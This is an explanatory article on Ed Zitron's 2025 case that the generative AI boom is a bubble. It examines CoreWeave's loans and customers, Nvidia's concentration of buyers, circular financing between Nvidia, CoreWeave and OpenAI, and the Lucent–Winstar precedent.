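# Ed Zitron on Nvidia, CoreWeave and data centre financing in 2025

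## What did Ed Zitron argue in 2025, and how is AI computing paid for?

Ed Zitron is a British writer and publicist who argued throughout 2025 that the boom in generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, was a financial bubble. He writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, presents the weekly podcast *Better Offline* and runs a small public relations firm, EZPR. *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust* (Rose, 2026), a Guardian interview, reports that the newsletter had 67,000 subscribers in July 2025 and more than 80,000 by January 2026. The podcast had by then entered Spotify's top 20 technology shows, according to *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush, 2025). One complaint against him is that EZPR has had AI companies as clients, which Tommy Craggs (2026) explored in *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron*, a profile for Wired. Zitron told Craggs that his attacks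 on the industry had not lost the firm any business. The podcaster Guy Kawasaki, who interviewed him, says Zitron keeps his writing separate from client work and takes only clients he respects.

Zitron argued that a handful of companies were buying Nvidia's chips, partly with borrowed money, to run services that earned too little to pay for them. He made the case mainly in four free newsletters in 2025. *CoreWeave Is A Time Bomb*, published in March, examined the accounts of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and was about to sell shares to the public. *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, published on 21 July, was the fullest statement of his view, at nearly 14,500 words. *AI Is A Money Trap*, in August, covered start-ups that nobody wanted to buy and the importance of data centre construction to the US economy. *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* appeared in December, after Nvidia had circulated a memo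 denying any likeness to Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud. Zitron agreed that Nvidia was not a fraud, but questioned who would keep paying for its chips.

### Who pays whom

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. AI developers need thousands of them at once, first for training, in which they feed a model data to improve it, and then for inference, in which the model produces answers. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs used for AI. Its dominance comes partly from CUDA, software it launched in 2006 for running programs on its own chips. Developers who have built on CUDA must spend time and money to switch to a rival's hardware. Prices have risen with each generation. Zitron's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* gives starting prices for a single data centre GPU of about $10,000 in 2020, $25,000 in 2022 and $30,000 in 2024.

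The money for these chips passes through several companies. A programmer might pay $20 a month for Cursor, a code editor from the start-up Anysphere. Anysphere pays Anthropic and OpenAI to use the AI models that Cursor relies on. Those two developers rent computing, OpenAI chiefly from Microsoft in the years before 2025, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta are the hyperscalers, the very large data centre operators. Developers also rent from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out GPUs. Hyperscalers that run short of capacity rent from neoclouds too, because a new data centre takes years to build. Many of these customers sign take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. Hyperscalers and neoclouds buy GPUs from Nvidia, either directly or through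 server makers such as Dell and Supermicro.

Users' payments covered only part of the cost of AI computing in 2025. Perplexity, an AI search company, had revenue of $34 million in 2024 and spent $57 million on services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon alone. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, covered the shortfall at Perplexity and most other AI start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Hyperscalers could use profits from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services, though some were also borrowing by late 2025. Neoclouds had no older business to fund their spending. CoreWeave sold shares after filing an S-1, the disclosure document that the US securities regulator requires before a company's first public sale. It also borrowed through delayed-draw term loans, which a borrower can draw in instalments up to a limit, and pledged its GPUs and other assets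 as security.

Nvidia invests in some of the companies that buy from it. Vendor financing is when a seller lends its customers money to buy its products. Circular financing is a wider term for deals in which a supplier invests in a customer or guarantees it business. For example, Nvidia owned part of CoreWeave and had promised to buy its unsold capacity.

A data centre project in Abilene, Texas, involved most of these parties. Zitron wrote in *AI Is A Money Trap* that the neocloud Crusoe was constructing the buildings with $15 billion from Blue Owl Capital and another investment firm, and that Oracle, an established database company, was paying for $40 billion of GPUs for them. OpenAI was to use the chips and had agreed to pay Oracle $30 billion a year for computing from 2028. Zitron estimated OpenAI's revenue for the first seven months of 2025 at $5.26 billion.

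Companies count GPUs as capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Depreciation spreads the cost over the years in which the company expects to use the asset, so $100 million of GPUs reduces profit by about $17 million a year on a six-year schedule and about $33 million a year on a three-year one. Free cash flow, the cash a business generates after paying for its capex, falls straight away. Profit can therefore rise during a building boom while free cash flow falls. In the second quarter of 2025, the combined net income of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft was 73% higher than two years earlier, while their free cash flow was 30% lower, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Zitron quoted.

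AI start-ups usually publish annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Cursor's annualised revenue of $500 million in June 2025 meant that it earned about $42 million in a month. A company that loses subscribers in July will not earn the annualised figure it announced in June.

### The argument in six steps

Zitron never numbered his argument, but the four texts fit together as follows.

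1. Few customers pay enough for generative AI. He first argued this in *CoreWeave Is A Time Bomb*, where he took the company's small revenue outside its two largest contracts as a sign of thin demand. In *The Hater's Guide* he widened the count. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and 15.5 million paying subscribers, or about 3%. Apart from OpenAI, Anthropic and Anysphere, he found no company building or selling large language models, the systems that generate text, with more than $500 million in annualised revenue. Those levels were low for the sums invested. Growth was another matter: Anysphere had climbed from $200 million to $500 million between March and June.

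2. The companies selling it lose money. *The Hater's Guide* and *AI Is A Money Trap* both make this case, with Cursor as the main exhibit. At the end of May 2025 Anthropic began to sell priority access to its models in return for commitments in advance. In mid-June Anysphere cut back what Cursor's $20 plan bought and added a $200 plan. Zitron concluded that Anthropic's charges had broken Cursor's business model, an inference that he drew largely from the timing. By August he saw two options for Cursor: "die, or get acquired". It did neither. In November it raised $2.3 billion from investors, as he reported himself in December. That fits his picture of an industry living on outside money, but the money lasted longer than he had expected.

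3. GPU purchases therefore rest on expectation and rivalry. In March Zitron described Nvidia's sales as a measure of how much large technology companies will spend if they think their competitors are doing so. He returned to the point in *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* and added a technical reason for the expectation: a 2020 paper by OpenAI researchers had reported that language models improve as developers make them larger, which encouraged everyone to buy more chips. His evidence about motive is circumstantial. He points out that hyperscalers rarely disclose what they earn from AI, and reasons that they would boast of good numbers if they had them. The buyers' own explanation was demand. The investment firm Blackstone, which owns a data centre developer, reported technology companies willing to sign leases of 15 to 20 years.

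4. Nvidia's growth depends on those purchases. Zitron sets this out in *The Hater's Guide*: data centre chips brought in 88% of Nvidia's revenue, five companies accounted for about 42% of the total, and investors expected Nvidia to sell more every quarter.

5. The US stock market depends on Nvidia and its buyers. This too comes from *The Hater's Guide*. The "Magnificent 7" (Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Tesla and Amazon) made up about 35% of the market's value, and Nvidia about 19% of that. Multiplied together, the two figures put Nvidia at just under 7% of the market, somewhat below the 8% that Zitron states. He goes too far when he writes that five or six companies' GPU purchases hold up the full 35%. Apple and Tesla are part of that 35%, and in the same text he describes both as only lightly committed to AI.

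6. A slowdown at any one buyer could spread. In *The Hater's Guide* Zitron argues that a mere hint of smaller orders might be enough, and cites the fall in Nvidia's shares in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that it could build a strong model cheaply. The episode supports him on how fast fear travels. It also shows that fear can pass, since the shares had recovered to $170 by July. In *AI Is A Money Trap* he carried the argument from the stock market to the whole economy. The investor Paul Kedrosky had told him that AI spending of all kinds came to around half of US growth in the second quarter of 2025, so a cut in capex would slow the economy directly, with lay-offs and losses at pension funds to follow.

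Parts of this argument can be true without the rest. Nvidia's reliance on a few customers would be a risk to its shareholders even if AI became very profitable, because a satisfied customer may still decide it has enough chips. Poor returns need not cause a crash while the main buyers are four of the richest companies in the world and can cover AI losses from their other businesses. Zitron therefore has to explain why the buying would stop. In July he expected growth to slow at one of the large companies, which would then cut whatever was losing the most money. By December he had added a second scenario, in which venture funds run short of money or lose patience and start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can no longer pay for computing. The hyperscalers and neoclouds that rent it to them could then neither justify more GPUs nor borrow to buy them. The second scenario is more dangerous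 for neoclouds than the first, because they depend on loans in a way that Microsoft does not.

### The Rot Economy

Zitron blames all this on what he calls the Rot Economy. In a February 2023 essay of that name, he argued that investors had stopped asking whether a business was profitable, durable and useful to its customers, and rewarded growth alone. He said managers responded by hiring and dismissing people in bulk and letting products decay so long as revenue rose. His main example was Meta, whose shares jumped after it dismissed 11,000 people and promised a "year of efficiency", although it had just lost $13.7 billion on virtual reality, a project investors had punished it for months before. He thought venture capital made things worse, because a fund profits when it sells a company on at a higher price, whether or not the company ever makes money.

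In June 2024 he added that the technology industry had run out of ideas that could produce very fast growth. On this view, ChatGPT arrived at a convenient time because it gave chief executives a story about the future and something large to spend money on, and the spending made them look busy.

The claim that investors prize growth is hard to dispute, though Zitron's own examples show how losses can mislead. In 2023 he wrote that Uber might never make a profit, but by December 2025 he allowed that it had "turned things around somewhat". The claim that large companies turned to AI in desperation is weaker. Dan Luu's critical review from 2026, *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, compares it with the companies' accounts. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025, Alphabet's by 14% and 15%, and Microsoft's by 15% and 17%. Zitron replies in effect that this growth came mostly from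 older products, not AI. If so, the companies were not short of growth when they began buying GPUs, and fear of being overtaken by a rival explains the purchases better than a lack of ideas does.

### What "The Hater's Guide" predicts

In *The Hater's Guide*, Zitron writes of the collapse, "I don't know when, I don't know how", but adds that he cannot see how he is wrong. He expects Nvidia's momentum to slow "at some point" and ordinary people's retirement savings to suffer when it does.

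Zitron also does not forecast the end of the largest technology companies, though he does not promise their survival: "I am not saying that any of the Magnificent 7 are going to die". He was harsher in a November 2024 talk, quoted by Luu, in which he called Meta "kind of a dying company".

Zitron's main forecast had no date at first, but he also made several firmer predictions. He wrote in July that AI agents, programs meant to carry out tasks without supervision, would never work. He also wrote that OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom would not build their planned AI chip in 2026, and that OpenAI was "effectively dead" unless it became a for-profit company by the end of 2025. In March he had doubted whether CoreWeave could last six months. Later in the year he put dates on the bubble itself, at least in the titles of two newsletters for paying subscribers: "AI Bubble 2027" and, in December,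 "How The AI Bubble Bursts In 2026".

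## Could CoreWeave carry its debt?

CoreWeave started in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, a cryptocurrency miner. Its three founders, who had worked at a natural gas fund, switched to renting out GPUs when crypto prices fell in 2019, then turned to AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By the end of 2024 the company ran more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres, and its revenue had grown from $16 million to $1.9 billion in two years. In March 2025 it was preparing a share sale that would value it at about $35 billion.

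Zitron concluded from the S-1 that CoreWeave was close to failure. The company had lost $863 million in 2024. Microsoft accounted for 62% of revenue, and Microsoft and one unnamed customer together for 77%. CoreWeave owed about $8 billion and was relying on Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that had left bankruptcy only the year before, for new capacity. Zitron conceded that the share sale might keep CoreWeave going for a year, but he expected loan payments of more than $500 million a quarter by October 2025 and no profit to cover them.

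### The 2024 loss

Zitron calculated that CoreWeave spent $1.43 for every dollar of revenue. The ratio is about right, but it makes renting out GPUs look unprofitable, which it was not in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave had operating income of $324 million that year, after running costs and depreciation but before interest and tax. CoreWeave's overall loss came from nearly $1.2 billion of other charges.

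Much of that loss was probably not cash. CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, the final version of the S-1, gives an adjusted net loss of $65 million, about $800 million less than the official loss. Adjusted figures usually leave out share-based pay and changes in the book value of financial instruments, which cost a company no money at the time. Companies choose their own adjustments, so the $65 million figure is flattering, but the operating income does not depend on it.

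In the third quarter of 2024 CoreWeave had $117 million of operating income and paid $104 million in net interest, according to figures it published a year later. That left only $13 million for buying chips, while its capital expenditure for the year was $8.5 billion, more than four times its revenue. Zitron was right that CoreWeave could not pay for its growth out of earnings. It had to keep borrowing, so its survival depended on what lenders would accept as security.

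### How a loan secured on chips works

CoreWeave borrows against individual customer contracts. A customer agrees to rent a set amount of computing for several years. CoreWeave then sets up a subsidiary, which borrows most of the cost of the GPUs and pledges the chips and the contract to the lenders. The customer's payments go into the subsidiary's account. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared seven of the loan agreements in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* and found that lenders take their interest and principal from that account before the parent company receives anything. If the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the chips.

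The arrangement resembles a mortgage, except that GPUs lose value quickly. Zitron reported that renting an H100, the Nvidia chip used as collateral for CoreWeave's first large loan, cost between $4.70 and $8 an hour in late 2023 and $1.90 in March 2025. Lenders who seized such chips would recover less each year, so they want their principal back early. From January 2025, that loan's terms tied CoreWeave's quarterly repayments to the depreciated value of the GPUs.

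Falling rental prices do less harm during a contract, because the customer keeps paying the agreed rate. The danger is debt that outlasts the contract. CoreWeave designed its earlier loans so that the customer's payments would clear them before the contract ended. It relaxed that principle in August 2026 with a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years against contracts averaging about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). For roughly the last two years of the loan, the lenders will depend on CoreWeave finding someone to rent used chips. Zitron's worry about collateral applies better to this loan than to the ones he was writing about.

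### The loan arithmetic

Two delayed-draw term loans made up most of the debt in the S-1. The asset manager Blackstone and the hedge fund Magnetar led both. CoreWeave had drawn all $2.3 billion of the first, DDTL 1.0, and still owed about $2 billion, which it had to repay by March 2028. It had drawn half of the $7.6 billion limit on the second, DDTL 2.0, and had 60 months to repay each sum it drew.

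Zitron's figures of at least $892 million a year on the first loan and $760 million on the second are not interest, although he calls them "interest payments". The table shows a first year of payments, calculated from the rates and dates he quotes and his assumption that CoreWeave repays the principal in equal instalments.

| | DDTL 1.0 | DDTL 2.0, half drawn | DDTL 2.0, fully drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
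| Amount owed | $2.0bn | $3.8bn | $7.6bn |
| Interest rate | 14.11% | 10.53% | 10.53% |
| Interest in a year | $282m | $400m | $800m |
| Principal in a year | $615m | $760m | $1,520m |
| Total | $897m | $1,160m | $2,320m |
| Zitron's "interest" | $892m | $760m | $1,520m |

Zitron's interest figure for DDTL 1.0 is close to interest and principal combined, and his figure for DDTL 2.0 is principal alone. Interest on the two loans was about $680 million a year, well under half of what he stated, but total payments came to about $2.1 billion and would reach $3.2 billion if CoreWeave drew the rest of DDTL 2.0. His warning of more than $2 billion a year in interest is right, and even a little cautious, as an estimate of total debt service.

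His argument weakens when he then compares those payments with CoreWeave's 2024 revenue. Revenue grew more than eightfold that year, so many of the chips had been rented out for only a few months, and the undrawn half of DDTL 2.0 would pay for chips that had not yet earned anything. By the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave's quarterly revenue had reached $1.36 billion.

Zitron also thought DDTL 2.0 would block further borrowing, because its terms required CoreWeave to use any new debt to pay off old debt. He noticed a way round this in the S-1 but did not pursue it. A separate subsidiary would borrow the money needed for a new contract with OpenAI, worth up to $11.9 billion over five years.

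### Could the customers leave?

A loan secured on a customer contract is at risk if the customer cancels. Zitron wrote that big customers could "simply cancel contracts on a whim", and had two reports about Microsoft in mind. In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen said Microsoft had walked away from more than a gigawatt of data centre capacity, roughly London's total. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had also dropped some of its commitments to CoreWeave over delays and missed deadlines. CoreWeave disputed the Financial Times report.

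Take-or-pay contracts, typically lasting two to five years, produced 96% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1*, so it is wrong to say that customers can leave "on a whim". But Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan*, reads the filed contracts as requiring customers to pay only if CoreWeave delivers. On that reading, a late data centre can let a customer leave, which is consistent with the Financial Times account.

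Microsoft went on to pay CoreWeave far more than before, whatever it dropped. Elizabeth Lopatto (2025) noted in The Verge that Microsoft accounted for 71% of CoreWeave's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and 67% in the third. The third-quarter figure was about $910 million, compared with $1.2 billion in all of 2024. Lopatto was not reassured by this, because Microsoft builds its own data centres and could become CoreWeave's largest competitor.

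CoreWeave had said that Microsoft would make up less than half of its contracted future revenue after the OpenAI deal. Zitron repeated this as half of revenue, which is a different measure. Microsoft's share of revenue rose from 35% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, according to a table in the annual report quoted in the wiki *Primary documents*. The table gives no percentage for any other customer in 2025, which usually means that each was below 10%.

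The second large customer of 2024 remains unidentified. Zitron calls it "Customer C" and, relying on a report in The Information, believes it is Nvidia, which had agreed in 2023 to spend $1.3 billion over four years renting its own chips from CoreWeave. That averages $325 million a year, which is close to the customer's share of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue (15%, or about $290 million). CoreWeave's later annual report lists the customer only as "Customer B".

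Zitron read the revenue from all other customers as a sign of thin demand, but it was about $440 million, nearly double the whole company's revenue in 2023. He also argued in the same newsletter that Microsoft was probably renting from CoreWeave on behalf of OpenAI, which would be demand for generative AI. The $440 million shows that CoreWeave had few buyers, but it is weak evidence of how much computing they wanted. A writer for Fortune (2025) also objected at the time of the share sale that CoreWeave was a poor guide to the rest of the industry because many of its problems were specific to the company.

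### Core Scientific and the buildings

CoreWeave had agreed to take more than 500 megawatts of data centre capacity from Core Scientific, a cryptocurrency miner, but Zitron doubted that this capacity would ever exist. Core Scientific had gone public and filed for bankruptcy, both in 2022. In 2024 it earned $485 million from cryptocurrency and only $24 million from hosting the kind of computing that AI needs, all of it for CoreWeave. Analysts at the investment bank Needham had warned that almost all of a typical miner's infrastructure would "need to be bulldozed" before it could host that kind of computing.

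Money was a smaller obstacle for Core Scientific than Zitron suggested. The company had committed to spending about $1.14 billion on construction and equipment, but CoreWeave was to reimburse $899 million of it. Core Scientific's $836 million in cash could easily cover the remaining $240 million or so, though it might have to pay some bills before CoreWeave reimbursed it.

Zitron also overstated how much CoreWeave depended on Core Scientific. He wrote that Core Scientific was building CoreWeave's "entire infrastructure", and found it suspicious that both companies reported about 1.3 gigawatts of contracted power. But Core Scientific's total included electricity for mining bitcoin, and its agreement with CoreWeave covered 500 megawatts, less than 40% of CoreWeave's total. CoreWeave was already running 360 megawatts, and Core Scientific's hosting revenue was too small to account for that.

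Zitron was more convincing about outside builders in general. Bisnow reported from the S-1 that CoreWeave owned none of its data centres at the time. In November 2025 CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast and disclosed that an outside developer had fallen behind at an important site, according to SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave's stock wavers on data center delay and lower revenue forecast* (2025). Depending on outside developers is a serious weakness for a company whose customers can stop paying if capacity arrives late. CoreWeave had tried to buy Core Scientific in July, after a rejected approach in 2024, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted against the deal in October.

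### From the share sale to October 2025

Zitron had expected the share sale to raise about $4 billion. CoreWeave later planned to raise about $2.3 billion (Quartr, *CoreWeave (CRWV) Registration Filing summary*, 2025). On 27 March it settled for $1.5 billion, at $40 a share. About $1.42 billion of this went to CoreWeave, $42 million to the underwriting banks and $35 million to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. The three founders kept nearly 80% of the votes, so new investors had little say in how much the company borrowed.

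Investors kept CoreWeave's plan going, although the company had so much less cash than Zitron had assumed that it should have run into trouble sooner than he predicted. By early June its shares had risen by about 250%. The company sold $1.75 billion of notes, and at the end of July it closed a $2.6 billion loan, DDTL 3.0, to equip data centres for OpenAI, as CoreWeave (2025) announced. Zitron had thought DDTL 2.0 would make this kind of loan difficult to get.

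In June, Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who compared CoreWeave to WeWork, the office rental company that abandoned its share sale in 2019. He said lenders were charging CoreWeave 10% to 15% interest and could demand faster repayment if a client such as Microsoft left. He asked why a company with such creditworthy customers had to pay so much. In September, the short seller Kerrisdale Capital, which stood to profit if the shares fell, argued that CoreWeave was a debt-funded chip rental business with nothing to keep competitors out.

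Zitron had said much the same about competition, arguing that anyone with enough money could build another CoreWeave. In its prospectus, the company said that typical AI systems achieve only 35% to 45% of their chips' theoretical performance and that its own software platform did better. It also cited a 2023 industry speed test in which its cluster finished 29 times faster than the next best competitor. The result depends partly on how many chips each entrant uses, so it is better evidence of skill at building large clusters than of a lasting advantage.

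October 2025 passed without a funding crisis, so Zitron's six-month forecast failed. CoreWeave was under the strain he had foreseen, with third-quarter interest of $311 million and operating income of only $52 million. But its contracted orders had nearly doubled in three months to about $56 billion, as Gerut (2025) reported for Fortune, and lenders were willing to finance them. Zitron had estimated the payments reasonably well but underestimated how readily CoreWeave could raise more money.

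### CoreWeave in 2026

Every figure was larger by the third quarter of 2026. The table combines CoreWeave's earlier accounts with the figures Dina (2026) reported in November in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

| Third quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $584m | $1,365m | $3,660m |
| Operating income | $117m | $52m | $207m |
| Interest | $104m | $311m | $846m |
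| Net loss | $360m | $110m | $709m |

CoreWeave's operating income covered all of its interest in 2024, a sixth in 2025 and a quarter in 2026. This comparison makes its position look somewhat worse than it is, because depreciation reduces operating income without using cash. But CoreWeave has little of that cash to spare, because it has to repay the loans on its chips while the chips are still worth renting.

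CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026, nearly six times the figure that alarmed Zitron, and interest was running at $3.4 billion a year. Revenue had grown slightly faster than debt. The company's debt was about 4.2 times its annual revenue at the end of 2024, and about 3.6 times the $13 billion to $13.3 billion of revenue it expected for 2026. Contracted orders had risen from $15.1 billion at the end of 2024 to $132.5 billion. In March 2025 Zitron had estimated that CoreWeave would need more than $39 billion to build all the capacity it had contracted for, and could not see where the money would come from. The company later forecast capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026 alone.

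Investors became alarmed a year later than Zitron had predicted. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% in October 2026, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reported that bonds issued in June at 9.675% were yielding about 15% by mid-October. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, about twice the figure a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). Such figures tend to overstate the true odds, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk.

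CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new type of technology company and act "irrationally" (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*). He could point to strong demand. In August he had described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Fortune, 2026), and orders rose by another $28 billion between June and September. But the orders don't show bondholders whether enough money will be left for them after the lenders on each contract have been paid.

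Those lenders were still keen in early December 2026, when a CoreWeave subsidiary borrowed $4.35 billion and investors offered more than $10 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). The six-year loan was secured on chips for a Meta contract and charged three percentage points over the benchmark rate. CoreWeave had paid 9.62 points over the benchmark on DDTL 1.0. This partly answers the critic who had asked why its customers' good credit did not lower its borrowing costs. By 2026 it did, but only on loans supported by a strong customer's contract. The parent company's own bonds were paying about twice as much, and its finance chief said it would sell no more unsecured debt at such yields through 2027.

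The parent has to find its money elsewhere. *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 7 December the company announced it had arranged more than $9.5 billion, including the Meta loan, and that its existing contracts were funded through 2027. The trading firm Jane Street was to pay $3 billion for shares and warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. It has also ordered $6 billion of computing from CoreWeave. A new customer was to pay more than $1.5 billion in advance. *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that CoreWeave would have to refund that money where the contracts become cancellable, so if a data centre is late, it could have to return cash as well as lose the customer.

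## Does Nvidia depend on too few buyers, and on money they borrow?

CoreWeave was a small customer for Nvidia. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, estimated that it accounted for about $8 billion, or 6%, of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. That looks slightly high, because CoreWeave's capital expenditure that year was $8.5 billion, which also had to pay for things other than chips. The hyperscalers bought far more, and Zitron argued in *The Hater's Guide* that Nvidia relied on them too heavily, as did the stock market through its reliance on Nvidia.

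### Five companies and 42% of revenue

Zitron took his figures from a May 2025 report by Laura Bratton of Yahoo Finance. Microsoft accounted for 18.9% of Nvidia's revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5%, Alphabet for 5.6% and Tesla for 0.9%. He gives the total as 42.4%, though the rounded shares add up to 42.2%. Tesla's share is so small that the argument is mainly about the other four companies. Data centre chips brought in 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so it had little other revenue to make up the loss if those four bought less.

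Nvidia does not name its largest customers, so these shares are estimates, and others differ widely. The Fortune article *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks* (Tully, 2025) reports that three unnamed customers produced 52% of Nvidia's sales in a single quarter of 2025, and that analysts took them to be Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Bratton's estimates for the same three companies add up to only 32%. Part of the gap may arise because some large customers in Nvidia's accounts could be server makers, such as Dell or Supermicro, rather than the companies that end up using the chips. On either estimate, a few buyers accounted for a large share of Nvidia's sales.

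Zitron also argued that Nvidia's growth was slowing, but some of his growth rates are wrong. He gave annual growth of 101%, 94%, 78% and 69% for the four quarters to April 2025. The 94% is correct. Revenue was $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024, according to AlphaStreet's *NVDA Earnings*, and $18.1 billion a year earlier, according to Morningstar. The 101% should be 122%, so annual growth slowed more sharply than he wrote.

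His quarter-on-quarter rates of 69%, 59%, 12% and 12% err in the other direction. Together they would have more than tripled Nvidia's revenue in a year, but by his own account it rose 69%. If the two 12% figures are right, growth slowed mildly, from an average of about 16% in the two earlier quarters to 12%.

Growth then picked up again. Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025, up 62% on the year. Nvidia (2026) reported $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, up 106%, and revenue in the next quarter was $115.8 billion, up 103%. Data centres had by then reached 93% of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

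The hyperscalers had a reason to buy less from Nvidia even if AI proved profitable. Nvidia kept nearly 80% of its revenue after the direct cost of its products, against just under 50% at its rival AMD, and its biggest customers were paying for that margin. Tully says Google had largely moved to its own chips, while Amazon and Microsoft were developing theirs. Microsoft had the most to gain, since 47% of its capital expenditure went on Nvidia chips, according to Bratton. Nvidia wanted customers too small to design their own chips, and it was willing to help them pay.

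### GPU orders and the stock market

Zitron leaves out what the buyers earn from their other businesses when he claims that GPU purchases hold up 35% of the US stock market. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta made about $350 billion in net profit in the four quarters before Tully's article, nearly all of it from advertising, software, shopping and ordinary cloud services. If they stopped buying GPUs, Nvidia would lose about two-fifths of its sales, but the four companies would keep those profits and save a lot of cash.

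Their shares could still fall. Investors pay for expected growth as well as present profit, and the Magnificent 7 produced nearly 48% of the 2024 return on the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. A company that cut its orders would signal to investors that it expected less from AI. The 35% is therefore a fair measure of how much of the market has some exposure to AI, but most of that value does not depend on GPU orders.

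Events in November 2026 provided a partial test. Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"*, reported that Nvidia's shares had fallen 40% in a month and the Nasdaq index more than 4.5% in a day. In July 2025 Nvidia made up about 7.5% of the S&P 500, and at that weight a 40% fall would by itself take 3% off the index. The rest of the market was plainly nervous too. But nobody had stopped buying GPUs, since Nvidia had just reported that its revenue had doubled. Investors were worried about AI debt in general and about Nvidia's management, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal. The board reinstated him 11 days later.

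### How the money goes round

Nvidia's dealings with CoreWeave are the standard example of circular financing. They work as follows.

1. Nvidia invests in CoreWeave. It put $250 million into the March 2025 share sale and owned just over 6% of the company that autumn.
2. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's GPUs.
3. CoreWeave borrows against those GPUs and its customers' contracts, and buys more GPUs with the loans.
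4. Nvidia rents some of the GPUs back, under the 2023 agreement worth $1.3 billion over four years.
5. Nvidia promises to buy computing that CoreWeave cannot sell. In September 2025 it agreed to take up to $6.3 billion of unsold capacity through 2032.

Most of the money that reaches Nvidia this way comes from CoreWeave's lenders. Nvidia's $250 million would have paid for less than two weeks of CoreWeave's 2024 capital expenditure. Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity helps CoreWeave more, because it reassures lenders when CoreWeave's customers are start-ups without credit ratings. Nick Del Deo, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, told Tully that it was "like cosigning on a loan". But the promise covers $6.3 billion over six or seven years, or about $1 billion a year, and CoreWeave was already bringing in more than that each quarter.

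OpenAI's planned deal with Nvidia was much larger. Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in ten stages. At each stage, Nvidia would put in $10 billion, OpenAI would find another $40 billion, and about $30 billion of the total would be spent on Nvidia chips. Nvidia would have received about three dollars in sales for every dollar it invested, while OpenAI would have had to borrow most of its share. By December 2025, Nvidia was calling the plan a letter of intent. Zitron wrote in *The More You Buy, The More You Lose*, a newsletter from the summer of 2026, that Nvidia later invested $30 billion in OpenAI.

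CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, rejected the word "circular". He told a Fortune conference that demand had outrun supply so violently that chipmakers, cloud companies and even copper miners had to work together (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Outsiders see a circular economy. CoreWeave's CEO sees a 'violent change'*). The shortage was real and explains why CoreWeave's customers signed long contracts, but not why Nvidia had to promise to buy capacity that nobody else wanted. If computing was so scarce, the promise would cost Nvidia nothing, yet lenders evidently valued it.

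Intrator also said that no customer made up more than 30% of CoreWeave's contracted orders. That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's contracts, which were worth $22.4 billion, or 40% of the roughly $56 billion in total orders at the time. He may have been counting newer orders.

### Lucent and Winstar

Critics of these deals often mention Lucent, which made telephone and internet equipment and was one of the most admired companies of the late 1990s. Lucent lent its customers money to buy its products. One customer, Pathnet, had barely $100 million of equity and $350 million of high-interest debt when Lucent agreed to lend it $440 million, more than the full price of the equipment. Lucent recorded the sales as revenue and the loans as assets. That is ordinary accounting as long as the customers can repay, but many had built networks that few people needed.

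Winstar, a wireless network company, was Lucent's best-known failure. In 1998 the two signed a $2 billion equipment and finance agreement. In April 2001 Winstar missed $75 million in interest payments, and Lucent refused to lend it the remaining $400 million of a $1 billion loan. Winstar filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion on the same day. Lucent had already admitted to wrongly recording $125 million of sales. Lucent's shares fell from $75 at the end of 1999 to $2.99 in September 2005.

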